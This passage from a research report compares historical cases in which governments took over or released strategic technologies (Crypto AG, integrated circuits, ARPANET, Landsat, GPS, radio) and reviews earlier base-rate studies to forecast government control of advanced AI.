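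They needed that control to make decisions nobody could have foreseen. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, one of the company's engineers, had gone to Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently fixed the weakness in the machines. The chief executive, who knew who really owned the company, dismissed him. Most of the staff did not know about the owners and believed they were selling secure equipment.

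Owning Crypto AG helped the CIA and the BND keep the operation going for decades, although it drew suspicion. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and after his release he spoke to the press about his doubts. The BND sold its share to the CIA soon afterwards because it feared exposure. The CIA stayed until 2018, when the owners sold off the company's assets. By then Crypto AG had sold machines to more than 120 countries.

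### When secrecy leads to ownership

When governments could use the law openly, they usually got secrecy without taking over private firms. Officials could order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, classify a private company's enrichment process and vet a contractor's employees. Crypto AG is the only takeover among the cases compared here in which secrecy was clearly the main reason, and there the agencies had to hide the fact that they controlled the company. Britain's refusal to let ICI run its atomic work in 1941 is a partial second example, but the state was already paying for most of that research.

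There may have been other cases like Crypto AG, whose takeover stayed hidden for almost fifty years. A successful secret takeover leaves no statute or parliamentary debate for historians to find, so the number of known cases is a minimum. Still, secret takeover suits a single small supplier much better than an industry with thousands of employees and public accounts.

Government ownership can also help when using the secret requires something scarce. The American government kept ownership of its nuclear weapons and the material for them after the physics had spread, because a rival who understood the physics still needed the material. Public-key cryptography required no scarce material, so anybody with the published method and a computer could use it.

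The timing of government action matters most for technologies that consist mainly of knowledge. Hatz notes that before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with at best limited or ambiguous success, even though few people were involved. While only a few laboratories hold the knowledge, a government can either own them or restrict them by law. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United States used legal restrictions in June 2026, when it required export licences for two of a private company's AI models. Once anyone can download the knowledge, as with AI models whose developers publish their weights, buying the company that produced it will not make it secret again.

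## The size of the civilian market

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a working transistor by the end of 1947. It wanted the device for telephone exchanges and worried that the armed forces would classify it and restrict it to military use. Slomovic (1988) reports in *Anteing Up*, a history of the US government's role in microelectronics, that Bell told the armed forces about the transistor only a week before announcing it to the public. The armed forces did not try to classify it.

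A company with civilian customers has more to lose from state control, and more power to resist it. It can survive without a government contract, so it can refuse terms that Power Jets had to accept. Its customers and investors may lobby against a takeover, and foreign buyers may look for another supplier if one happens. Civilian sales also pay for research that the armed forces can use. If a takeover ended those sales, the government would have to pay for the research itself.

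Civilian customers help a company bargain over contracts, but they can't protect it from a law that orders a takeover. They may even make a takeover more tempting, because a government that can no longer get what it wants as a buyer has lost one of the main alternatives to ownership. Civilian sales also help only if they are profitable, and Rolls-Royce's contract with Lockheed was not.

### Integrated circuits

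The US government was at first the only customer for integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major American semiconductor company in 1960, decided not to use them in its new 360 series of computers. Large-scale production began only after NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force for its Minuteman II missile. The economist John Tilton published these figures in 1971, and Slomovic reproduces them:

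| Year | Total US shipments | Shipments to the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

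Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold over these six years, but civilian sales grew faster. Tilton's figures for government purchases in the first three years are estimates. His figures also include purchases by civilian agencies such as NASA, so the military share probably fell below half before 1967. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives another series in which the government's share also fell, but with different timing. It was already down to 55 percent in 1965 and reached 10 percent in 1978.

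The government helped create this civilian market. It paid high prices for early circuits, which gave companies a reason to start production, and their costs fell as they gained experience. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, three doublings would cut costs to between about a third and a half of their original level. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies.

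The makers also depended less on the government than early sales of integrated circuits suggest. In 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit but only 39 percent of all semiconductor devices by value, so the industry already had a large civilian business in products such as transistors.

In the early years, the armed forces could make a supplier share its designs with a second manufacturer so that no weapon depended on a single company. By the 1970s, commercial chips often performed better than military ones, which took longer to get through procurement but could survive more heat and vibration. The armed forces also wanted suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon was in service, long after commercial customers had stopped buying it. Computer makers had outgrown government demand even sooner. By 1966, federal agencies had no more than a tenth of American computer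 installations.

In 1980 the Defense Department launched the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to catch up, planning to spend about $200 million over six years. According to Mowery, the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives. Intel refused to take part. Slomovic reports that other companies did not bid because they disliked the specialized designs and possible security restrictions. Participants complained that these restrictions kept them out of much larger commercial markets and could help Japanese competitors. IBM combined its work for the programme with its own technology, which the department could not force it to share.

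The government responded by subsidizing research rather than taking over a chip maker. In 1987 it began paying half of the $200 million annual budget of Sematech, a research consortium of American semiconductor companies. Supporters argued that military orders alone could no longer sustain the industry, and that the country's defence needed strong commercial chip makers. This fits the idea that a government has more to lose from taking over a company with large civilian sales. But the decision came in peacetime from the Reagan administration, which was trying to sell public assets, so it is weaker evidence about what a government at war would do.

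### ARPANET and NSFNET

If a government already owns a technology, a large civilian market should make it easier to release the technology to a private operator, because the operator can expect to earn its costs back. The forerunners of the internet allow a comparison over time.

ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, built ARPANET to connect computers at universities and laboratories. By 1971 the network worked, but ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications service. History of Computer Communications' *Networking* describes how Larry Roberts, who ran the project, looked for a private organization to take over the network. AT&T turned him down, and BBN, the company that had built much of the network, showed little interest.

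People involved remember AT&T's part differently. *What if?* (eagle!wdr, 1981), an early online post, quotes a 1978 article in which Roberts wrote that AT&T declined to take over part of the network and offer a public service. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways* (2019) recalls that AT&T was asked only to join the network, and refused. On either account, no company wanted to run the network, and the Defense Communications Agency took charge of it in 1975.

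In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research, built a faster network called NSFNET. Its backbone, the main lines that connected regional networks, became the core of the American internet. Until June 1990, NSF allowed only traffic that supported "scientific research and other scholarly activities." Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking programme, interpreted this rule liberally, according to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020). He wanted to help a commercial market get started and then withdraw.

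Private companies were already doing much of the work. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), by Merit, the university consortium that managed the backbone, describes an upgrade that moved the core equipment from universities to the premises of MCI, a telephone company. In 1991 commercial networks set up their own exchange, where they could pass traffic to each other without following NSF's rules, according to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*. NSF switched off its backbone on 30 April 1995, when the internet had about 16 million users.

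NSF stopped running the backbone, without selling it, once universities and regional networks could buy the same service from commercial carriers. The armed forces had little reason to object because they had moved their operational traffic to a separate network in 1983. The government had also been willing to give up a network in 1971, but it found companies that wanted the business only the second time, which supports the civilian market as an explanation.

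### Landsat

The US government was more optimistic about Landsat, a series of satellites that NASA began launching in 1972 to photograph the Earth's land surface. Farmers, oil companies and government planners could use the images, which the US Geological Survey sold for roughly the cost of copying them.

In 1980 NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, predicted that raising prices for Landsat data five- to tenfold would bring in $30 million to $40 million a year. It thought sales and fees from foreign receiving stations could reach $140 million a year by 2000. Actual sales fell short of these predictions. *The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997) reports American sales of about $4 million in 1984, when Congress authorized the transfer of Landsat to private operation, and a peak of $14.6 million in 1991.

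EOSAT, a joint venture of the electronics company RCA and the aircraft maker Hughes, took over operations and sales in 1985. Prices had already risen sharply under NOAA, and EOSAT raised many of them further. Customers bought about 134,000 photographic images in 1979 at an average of $15, but fewer than 4,000 in 1989 at $150. Sales of digital tapes tripled over the same period even though their price rose fivefold, so some customers were willing to pay more. Universities and poorer countries bought much less.

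According to *The Landsat Legacy* (Williamson, 1997), running the system cost an estimated $25 million to $40 million, and sales could recover only about $10 million of that. The federal government was the largest customer, but no single agency would pay to keep the satellites going. *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), concluded that EOSAT's sales appeared too small to finance new satellites.

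In a 1992 law, the U.S. Congress declared that full commercialization "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future" and gave NASA and the Defense Department responsibility for the next Landsat satellite. Low sales were one reason. Williamson adds that American forces had used Landsat images to make maps for the Gulf War, that environmental researchers wanted an unbroken record, and that officials worried about a competing French system called SPOT. The government had paid for most of the programme throughout, and EOSAT kept operating the two older satellites, so the law mainly returned future satellites to government control rather than taking property from the company.

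The administration tried to release Landsat even though the market was small and three studies for the Commerce Department had not supported the idea. The size of the market had more effect on whether the release would last than on the decision to attempt it.

The Reagan administration also tried to sell the government's weather satellites, which had many more users. Foreign governments warned that they would start charging for weather data they had been exchanging for free. Both houses of Congress opposed the sale, and the satellites stayed public. People who get a service for free have reason to oppose its privatisation, so a large number of civilian users can help keep a technology in state ownership.

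### GPS

GPS shows this more clearly, because it gained an enormous number of users while its owner stayed the same. Its satellites broadcast precise time signals, and a receiver that picks up four of them can work out where it is. According to Weeden's (2025) history of GPS policy, the Pentagon memo that set up the programme in 1973 told its designers to consider civilian needs, and the Defense Department announced civilian access in 1981. President Reagan is popularly credited with opening the system to civilians in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but Weeden argues that Reagan's statement mainly gave civilian use more political support.

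The armed forces made the public signal less accurate to stop enemies from using it against the United States. Civilian users found ways around this, and the Department of Transportation even began developing a system to correct the errors for aircraft.

By the mid-1990s, the commercial GPS market had grown faster than anyone predicted, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. The U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report* set out a ban on degrading the GPS signal after 1 May 1996, unless the Defense Secretary submitted a plan with other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996, President Clinton promised to end the degradation within ten years and gave the Department of Transportation a joint role in overseeing the system. The Defense Department stopped degrading the signal in May 2000.

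Civilian users had won a better signal and more say over the system, but the Defense Department still owned the satellites and paid most of the costs. Companies could make money from receivers and maps, while the department earned nothing from a signal that anyone could pick up. It could in principle have charged for the signal. Congress ordered a study of user fees in 1984, and some defence officials revived the idea in the early 2000s because they saw civilian users as free riders. But fees would have discouraged use and given other countries a reason to build their own systems. A 2004 presidential policy kept the signal free.

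Foreign governments built alternatives anyway. The European Union started its Galileo programme in 1999, partly to avoid depending on a system under American military control.

| System and date | Civilian demand | What a private operator could earn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, early 1970s | Almost none outside research | Too little to interest a company | Stayed with the Defense Department |
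| Landsat, 1984 | About $4 million of US sales a year | Less than the running costs | Release, reversed in 1992 |
| Weather satellites, early 1980s | Many users, mostly without charge | Little, unless free exchange ended | Stayed public |
| NSFNET, 1995 | About 16 million internet users | Subscriptions and connection fees | Commercial carriers took over |
| GPS, 1996 | Fast-growing sales of receivers | Nothing from the open signal | Stayed with the Defense Department |

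In these cases, a private operator's expected earnings explain the outcome better than the number of civilian users does. Counting all GPS receiver sales as part of the civilian market for GPS would make the system look much easier to privatize than it was.

### Does the owner create the market?

The size of the civilian market may be a result of the ownership decision instead of a cause. Companies cannot sell a technology that only the state may own, so civilian sales will stay close to zero under a government monopoly. If the government leaves the technology private, its owners will look for customers and sales will probably grow. A comparison of the two groups would therefore show that governments own technologies with small civilian markets, even if no official had ever considered the market.

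Atomic energy fits this objection well. The United States had no private reactor business in 1954, but the law had banned one since 1946, so the lack of sales is very weak evidence about demand. A government can also shape a market without a full monopoly. NSF's rules kept most commercial traffic off its backbone, and deliberate errors made GPS less useful to civilians. Policy also contributed to Landsat's weak sales. The 1984 law required EOSAT to offer its basic data to all customers on the same terms, which limited the commercial deals it could make. According to NASA, the satellites then photographed mainly places with an obvious buyer, which left gaps in the record.

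American radio provides a test because control of most commercial stations changed twice within three years. Before 1917, private companies ran them, mainly to carry paid messages to and from ships and across oceans. The Navy then ran them until 1 March 1920. That November, the electrical company Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from KDKA in Pittsburgh. By the end of 1922, more than 500 stations had broadcasting licences, and by 1930 about 40 percent of American households had a radio.

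The government gave up control of radio before civilian demand grew large in the 1920s. When a House committee shelved the Navy's plan for a permanent monopoly in January 1919, hardly anyone expected broadcasting to become a major business. The objection is therefore right that a market can follow from release, and that later sales can't explain an earlier decision.

A state monopoly might not have prevented radio broadcasting, though. Private companies had been in the radio business for about two decades before 1917 without building a mass audience. Broadcasting became much more practical with better vacuum tubes, which the armed forces had ordered in large numbers during the war. When the BBC became a public corporation with a monopoly on British broadcasting in 1927, more than two million households already had licences to listen. Private companies made their radios, so state control of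 the transmitters was compatible with a large private market for receivers, as with GPS.

Measuring the civilian market at the date of the decision avoids the most obvious error, which is counting growth that came later. For radio in 1917, this means counting the modest message business, which did not stop the Navy from taking over, but not the broadcasting boom. For GPS in 1996, it means excluding smartphones.

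The date rule cannot remove the effects of earlier policy. This problem is worst for decisions to release a technology, because the government has often spent years limiting what civilians could buy. Before a takeover, the companies were private, so state ownership could not have suppressed their sales, although military orders and export controls may still have changed them. The size of the civilian market is therefore a more trustworthy variable for predicting takeover than release.

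Officials also act on what they expect, which forecasts made before the decision would measure better than sales figures. But officials who want to sell something have a reason to be optimistic, and NOAA's Landsat forecast was far too high. Sales of the closest private substitute are a useful check on such forecasts. In 1954 American power companies were already selling large amounts of electricity, so there was clearly demand for what a reactor could produce, even though no company could own one.

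## What earlier studies of government control found

Other researchers have studied government control, some to forecast who will control AI and others to explain why governments take over companies. Some used much larger samples than the nineteen cases compared here, but few measured takeovers of technology firms.

### A count of 27.5 inventions

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how often the US government has controlled important inventions. A research fellow posting as Luise wrote it to find a base rate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Luise took the cases from an unpublished list by Bill Anderson-Samways, who later ran the forecasting workshop with Oscar Delaney. The list covers 1886 to 2023 and totals 27.5 inventions, because some entries count as only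 part of one. It includes technologies with uses across the economy, ambitious projects that scientists had openly set out to achieve, and technologies with both helpful and harmful uses.

Luise counted the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying an invention just before its first success. Joint projects with companies or other countries could qualify, but ordinary regulation could not. The first synthetic virus scored 1 and the laser scored 0. The computer scored 0.33 because several groups had developed it.

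| Group | Inventions | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Less costly | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

An invention counted as costly if whoever completed it spent the equivalent of more than $1 billion, adjusted for the growth of the economy. That is about a thirtieth of this comparison's threshold for high capital intensity, so "costly" includes projects that a large company could easily afford.

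Luise concluded that war and cost mattered most. Luise counted each costly invention three times because AI is also expensive, which raised the overall rate to 31 percent. The rate was 30 percent in a scenario with ten years of cold war between the US and China, and 20 percent in a peaceful one. Luise found no clear decline in government control over time and presented all these numbers as exploratory.

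### Could chance explain the differences?

Wartime inventions were 1.8 times as likely as peacetime ones to be under government control. But the difference comes from only about seven government-controlled inventions, so reclassifying one or two of them would change it greatly.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a difference like this. It needs whole numbers, so we can round the wartime group to 5 of 15 and the peacetime group to 2 of 12. Imagine writing the 27 inventions on cards, marking the seven that the government controlled, and dealing the cards at random into a wartime pile of 15 and a peacetime pile of 12. The probability that exactly five marked cards land in the wartime pile is:

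**(ways to choose 5 of 15 × ways to choose 2 of 12) ÷ ways to choose 7 of 27 = (3,003 × 66) ÷ 888,030 = 22%**

The test then adds the probability of every other deal that is no more likely than this one. Deals with five or more marked cards in the wartime pile come up 30 percent of the time, and deals with two or fewer 11 percent. The total, called a two-sided p-value, is 0.41. If war made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in ten. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

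| Comparison | Rounded numbers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| War and peace, with 15.5 rounded down | 5 of 15 and 2 of 12 | 0.41 |
| War and peace, with 15.5 rounded up | 5 of 16 and 2 of 12 | 0.66 |
| Costly and less costly, with 19.5 rounded down | 3 of 8 and 5 of 19 | 0.66 |
| Costly and less costly, with 19.5 rounded up | 3 of 8 and 5 of 20 | 0.65 |

The result for war depends noticeably on how we treat half an invention, a sign of how little data there is. None of the four versions comes close to statistical significance at the 0.05 level.

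A high p-value doesn't prove that war and cost are irrelevant. If the true rates were 35 and 19 percent, a researcher would need about 120 inventions in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even if the list were a random sample, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 47 percent.

More data of the same kind would not fix a problem with the comparison of war and peace. Luise notes that it mostly compares the years from 1914 to the end of the Cold War with the years before and after, so anything else that distinguished those decades could explain the difference. The effects of war and cost are also hard to separate because governments run many of their most expensive research projects for military reasons.

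### What counts as control, and when

Readers on the forum questioned some of the scores. One objected that the aeroplane scored 0 although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during the Second World War. The reader also pointed out that decoding the human genome scored 0, although the US government started, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. Luise replied that the scores were imperfect but reasonable on average, and that most came from Anderson-Samways, who treated the Wright brothers as the inventors of the aeroplane.

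Another commenter argued that this rule would classify AI as a private technology whatever happened next, because researchers had invented neural networks, the basis of current AI, long ago. Luise replied that nobody knows which step toward AGI will be crucial, since it could be a scientific breakthrough or a huge increase in scale. A list that mixes early and late stages of past technologies therefore seemed acceptable to Luise.

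The objection about the aeroplane concerns the choice of date. The objection about the genome is more damaging because it applies at the moment of completion. Changing the genome's score from 0 to 1 would raise the peacetime rate from 19 to 28 percent and remove more than half of the gap between the wartime and peacetime rates.

The list also includes inventions from other countries. The automobile, which Karl Benz patented in Germany in 1886, counts as a technology that the US government did not control, though the government could hardly have controlled it. Including such cases lowers the rate of government control.

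The timing of Luise's measurement matters more for predicting takeover than any single score. Luise measured who was in control when an invention was completed, not whether a government later took it from private owners. The atomic bomb would therefore count in favour of government control although no government took it from a company, and the aeroplane counts against it although France later bought most of the country's aircraft makers. The 28 percent estimates how often the US government controls the creation of an important technology, so it shouldn't be used as the chance that a private AI company will be nationalized.

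Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a revised set of cases in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They dropped technologies developed outside the US or jointly with other countries, including the automobile and the Human Genome Project, and sorted 35 American innovations into five overlapping groups:

| Group | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
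| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Four of these rates are well above Luise's 28 percent, even though the same researcher compiled the original list. The base rate for government control therefore depends heavily on which technologies are sampled, though the two studies also define control differently. A statistical tool that weighted all five groups equally estimated a 59 percent chance of a government-led project for advanced AI, with a range of 21 to 88 percent.

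The workshop's average forecast was still only 34 percent after the participants saw these figures. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, but mostly by small amounts. One participant thought nationalization of AI was unlikely partly because the historical data contained no cases of nationalization. But the study counted only nationalization midway through development, and two participants thought the government would be more likely to act after a company had trained an impressive model. Most of the takeovers compared in this report also happened after the technology already worked.

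### Leung's three actors and three phases

In her 2019 thesis, Leung studied how the relationship between governments and companies changes as a technology matures. In her account, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue their research. The influence of all three depends on research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern.

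She expected a technology to pass through three phases, and dated them for the American cases as follows:

| Phase | What the model predicts | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and promise | The state pays for most early research | 1957–91 | 1953–79 | 1970–80 |
| Commercialization and proliferation | Private money replaces public money, and the technology spreads abroad | 1992–2000 | 1980–2000 | 1981–90 |
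| Consolidation and contestation | A few firms dominate, and the state restricts them more | From 2001 | From 2001 | From 1991 |

The third phase often begins after a shock. In biotechnology, the 2001 anthrax attacks made officials much more worried about biological weapons and led to new laws on research.

Much of the model fitted all three cases. Companies came to provide more of the research money and most of the innovation, so the state depended increasingly on buying from them. At the same time, the state tried harder to stop them from spreading the technology abroad, mainly through export controls. The model describes steps 1 and 2 on the control scale well, but nothing in it leads to state ownership.

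Leung found three reasons why the cases departed from her predictions:

- **Military or civilian beginnings.** Aerospace and cryptography began as defence technologies, so the state cared about security from the start. In biotechnology it first wanted economic growth and became seriously concerned about security only later.
- **The state as a necessary customer.** Aerospace fitted the model worst. Its companies could not survive without government contracts, which kept public research money important for longer and gave the state more power over them.
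- **Uneven public criticism.** Leung expected the public to object when firms sold technology to the state. This happened in cryptography, where companies such as Apple sold to ordinary consumers, but not in aerospace or biotechnology. Researchers clashed with firms over ethics only in biotechnology, mainly about patents.

The first two closely resemble two of this report's variables, military importance at birth and the size of the civilian market. Leung arrived at them in a different way, which is some support for including both. But she thought her evidence was too limited to show whether technologies with military origins face tighter restrictions later.

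The model's good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Leung built the model partly from intuition and refined it as she studied the three cases, so they were not an independent test. With three exceptions to explain and only three cases, almost any pattern could fit. She also considered nuclear technology, the best-known example of state ownership, but left it out because she rated it low for general usefulness and chose technologies with higher combined scores.

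Leung classed AI as a technology with civilian origins and predicted that the US government would increasingly control it through tools such as export controls. The US export licences for two AI models in June 2026 fit that prediction well.

### Why governments nationalize oil companies

Political scientists and economists have studied nationalization in other industries, where much more data is available. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examined takeovers of foreign-owned oil companies worldwide between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

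High prices make an oil field more valuable, but that alone doesn't explain why a government would take it. The three economists believe that foreign companies usually run oil fields more efficiently than state companies, so a government should do better by leaving the company in place and taxing it more when prices rise. In an article for VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, they explain that this often fails because the government is both a party to the tax agreement and its enforcer. The company's only protections are the government's own interest in future production and any courts or legislators who can make the government keep the agreement.

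The government's choice can be put simply:

**A government gains from seizing the company if the immediate gain is larger than the present value of the future income it gives up.**

Suppose a private company's greater efficiency is worth $1 billion a year to the government. If the government discounts future money by 10 percent a year, that income is worth $10 billion today. When oil is cheap and a seizure would bring in an extra $6 billion, the government gains more by leaving the company alone. If a boom raises the immediate gain to $15 billion, the government gains more by seizing the company, even though the country loses efficient production in the long run.

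Weak institutions make this more likely because they let leaders ignore the long run. A ruler who discounts the future by 25 percent a year values the same income at only $4 billion, so even the $6 billion gain is enough. These invented numbers illustrate why high prices and weak institutions have similar effects.

An earlier version of the study covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Most were in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and they almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The results held when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, so permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Venezuela do not fully explain them. This is much stronger evidence than either count of inventions.

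The evidence on prices is still weaker than one might expect from 73 cases, because every country faces the same world price. The sample contains many nationalizations but only a few price booms, and the boom of the 1970s coincided with other changes that could have encouraged takeovers.

VoxEU also gives examples of pressure that did not look like seizure at first. In 2006 Shell had to sell a majority stake in a Russian oil project to the state gas company Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened its licence. A count of nationalization laws alone would miss this sale, which clearly meets this report's definition of takeover.

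### Waves of nationalization

*The New Wave of Nationalization* (Mulder, 2026) looks beyond oil. Mulder, a historian at Cornell University, describes four waves of nationalization in the past hundred years and relates them to political urgency, monetary conditions and how easily investors can move their money abroad. The last column of the table below adds the takeovers in this comparison that fall within each wave.

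| Wave | Prices | Monetary system | Main targets | Takeovers compared here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–38 | Falling | End of the gold standard | Banks and industry | Junkers, French aircraft |
| 1945–52 | Rising | Fixed exchange rates | Industry, utilities and transport | None |
| 1970–79 | Rising | End of fixed exchange rates | Energy and commodities | Crypto AG, Rolls-Royce |
| Since 2020 | Rising | Floating exchange rates | Commodities, utilities and mining | None |

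Inflation makes a takeover cheaper if the government pays the owners with bonds. If prices rise 7 percent a year, a fixed payment due in ten years loses about half its value. Investors can demand higher interest to compensate, but former owners may have to accept whatever bonds the government offers.

Owners are in a stronger position when they can easily move money abroad. If investors expect more takeovers, they can sell their other assets in the country and make it harder for the government to borrow. In the 1930s many governments restricted moving money abroad, so they could nationalize without causing capital flight.

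Governments also copy each other. Mulder calls this a "demonstration effect", in which a successful takeover shows other governments that they could do the same. In 1975, the peak year of the third wave, 28 countries carried out 83 expropriations. The wave ended after the US central bank raised interest rates from 1979, which brought down inflation and slowed the world economy.

Neither monetary condition holds in every wave. Prices were falling in the 1930s, and investors can move money very easily today, yet governments nationalized property in both periods. Mulder argues that today's wave must have strong economic and geopolitical causes to occur despite such mobile capital. That may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any exception could be attributed to political urgency.

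Mulder also defines nationalization more broadly than this report does. He includes forced sales from one private owner to another, and he counts the US government's "dominant" stake in a rare earth producer, which need not be a majority. His estimate that governments nationalized between $239 billion and $544 billion of assets from 2016 to 2026 is therefore not a total for takeovers at step 4.

### Do these outside causes explain the technology cases?

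The six variables mostly describe the technology and don't include prices, inflation, political institutions or capital mobility. If these other causes were strong enough, similar technologies could end up under different owners simply because officials made their decisions in different places or decades.

Timing does not reliably distinguish the technologies governments took over from those they left private. Four of the seven takeovers happened during one of Mulder's waves, and the other three during a world war. But the US decided to leave all four technologies that stayed private alone during such periods too: aircraft manufacturing in 1917, computer manufacturing after 1945, and recombinant DNA and public-key cryptography in the 1970s.

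The country makes a much clearer difference. Only one of the five American decisions about whether to take over a technology ended in takeover, compared with all six decisions elsewhere. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015, or 0.06 if Crypto AG counts as American because the CIA was one of its buyers.

This could mean that American politics and law protect private owners unusually well, or it could reflect the choice of cases. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. A fairer sample would need many more foreign firms that stayed private.

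### From oil fields to technology firms

The finding about institutions applies fairly well to technology firms. Hugo Junkers had no independent court or parliament to protect him from the Nazi government, while American steel companies won their case against President Truman. But elected governments in France and Britain also took over aircraft and engine makers. Strong institutions seem to make it harder to seize a company without a law or payment, but to do less to stop a takeover that the legislature supports.

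The finding about prices applies poorly to strategic technologies. Governments took over oil companies when their assets were most valuable, but Junkers, Power Jets and Rolls-Royce were all short of money when they lost their independence.

The assets also differ. Like the obsolescing bargain, the logic fits an oil field better than a company whose value depends on products it has yet to develop. In the oil model's terms, a government that seizes such a company gains less immediately and loses more later than it would by seizing an oil field.

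Some technology businesses are more like oil. During a chip shortage, a foreign-owned chip factory would have valuable output that a government could use immediately, at least until the equipment became outdated. A foreign-owned data centre is similar because its owner can't easily move it.

The oil study covers only foreign owners, whereas governments in the technology cases mostly dealt with domestic companies. Mulder notes that European governments after 1945 could settle takeovers of domestic companies through their own political institutions, while taking foreign property risked diplomatic disputes or even armed conflict. So the oil results are a better guide to how a government might treat a foreign AI company's data centre than to whether the United States would take over an American AI company.

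## Which variables separate takeover from release

The larger datasets on government control barely cover takeovers of technology firms, so any test of the six variables must rely on the nineteen cases. The case histories suggest the hypothesis that, among technologies in private hands, a small civilian market is the best predictor of takeover, followed by war and secrecy, while capital intensity is a weak predictor. Two cases don't fit this hypothesis. Britain took over Rolls-Royce in 1971 although it had many civilian customers, and the United States left its aircraft makers private in 1917 although they had few.

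### Scoring the decisions to take

In the table below, H means high, L means low, and an asterisk marks a score that a reasonable person could reverse. State origin is high if the state paid for or ran any of the early work. The "At war" column, added to the six variables, shows whether the country was at war when it made the decision. This matters more for emergency powers than whether the technology emerged in war.

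| Case | State origin | Military at birth | Emerged in war | Capital | Secrecy | Civilian market | At war | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, US 1917 | L | L* | L | L | L* | H* | H | Yes |
| Aircraft, US 1917 | L | H* | H* | H* | L | L | H | No |
| Junkers, 1933 | L | H* | H | L | H* | H* | L | Yes |
| Aircraft, France 1936–37 | L | H* | H | H* | L | L | L | Yes |
| Nuclear work, UK 1941 | H* | H | H | H | H | L | H | Yes |
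| Power Jets, 1944 | H* | H | H | L | H | L | H | Yes |
| Computers and integrated circuits, US | H* | H | L* | L | L* | H* | L* | No |
| Crypto AG, 1970 | L | H* | H* | L | H | L* | L* | Yes |
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | L | H | H | H | L* | H* | L | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, US | H* | L | L | L | L | H* | L | No |
| Public-key cryptography, US | L* | L | L | L | H | H* | L | No |

Of the 66 scores on the six variables, 26 are open to dispute. The main reasons are:

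- **State origin.** Public money supported university research or a private firm in the four cases scored high. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography first, but the American decision concerned work that academics did independently.
- **Military importance at birth.** The Wright brothers built their aeroplane without a military order, though armies soon became the main buyers. Navies bought radio early, but so did shipping companies.
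- **Emergence in war.** American aircraft production reached a large scale only after the decision to leave it private. The ENIAC computer was a wartime project that its builders finished just as the war ended.
- **Capital intensity.** The scores for American and French aircraft are estimates of what large-scale production required. Junkers scores low because it was a single firm with only $5.2 million in assets.
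- **Secrecy.** The US Navy censored radio messages but did not try to keep the technology secret. Germany was hiding its rearmament in 1933, which is why Junkers scores high.
- **Civilian market.** Radio companies and Junkers sold mainly to civilians, but neither had a large business. Recombinant DNA firms had almost nothing to sell before 1980.

Sources disagree widely about the government's share of the integrated circuit market in 1965. Tilton puts it at 72 percent and Mowery at 55 percent, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) reports that the Apollo and Minuteman programmes alone used more than 95 percent of the chips made that year. The combined case scores high on civilian market because most computer buyers were already civilian, but circuits alone would score low until about 1966.

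### How often takeover followed

| Variable | Takeovers when high | Takeovers when low | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| State origin | 2 of 4 | 5 of 7 | −21 |
| Military importance at birth | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 | +42 |
| Emergence in war | 6 of 7 | 1 of 4 | +61 |
| Capital intensity | 3 of 4 | 4 of 7 | +18 |
| Need for secrecy | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 | +30 |
| Civilian market | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 | −30 |
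| At war when deciding | 3 of 4 | 4 of 7 | +18 |

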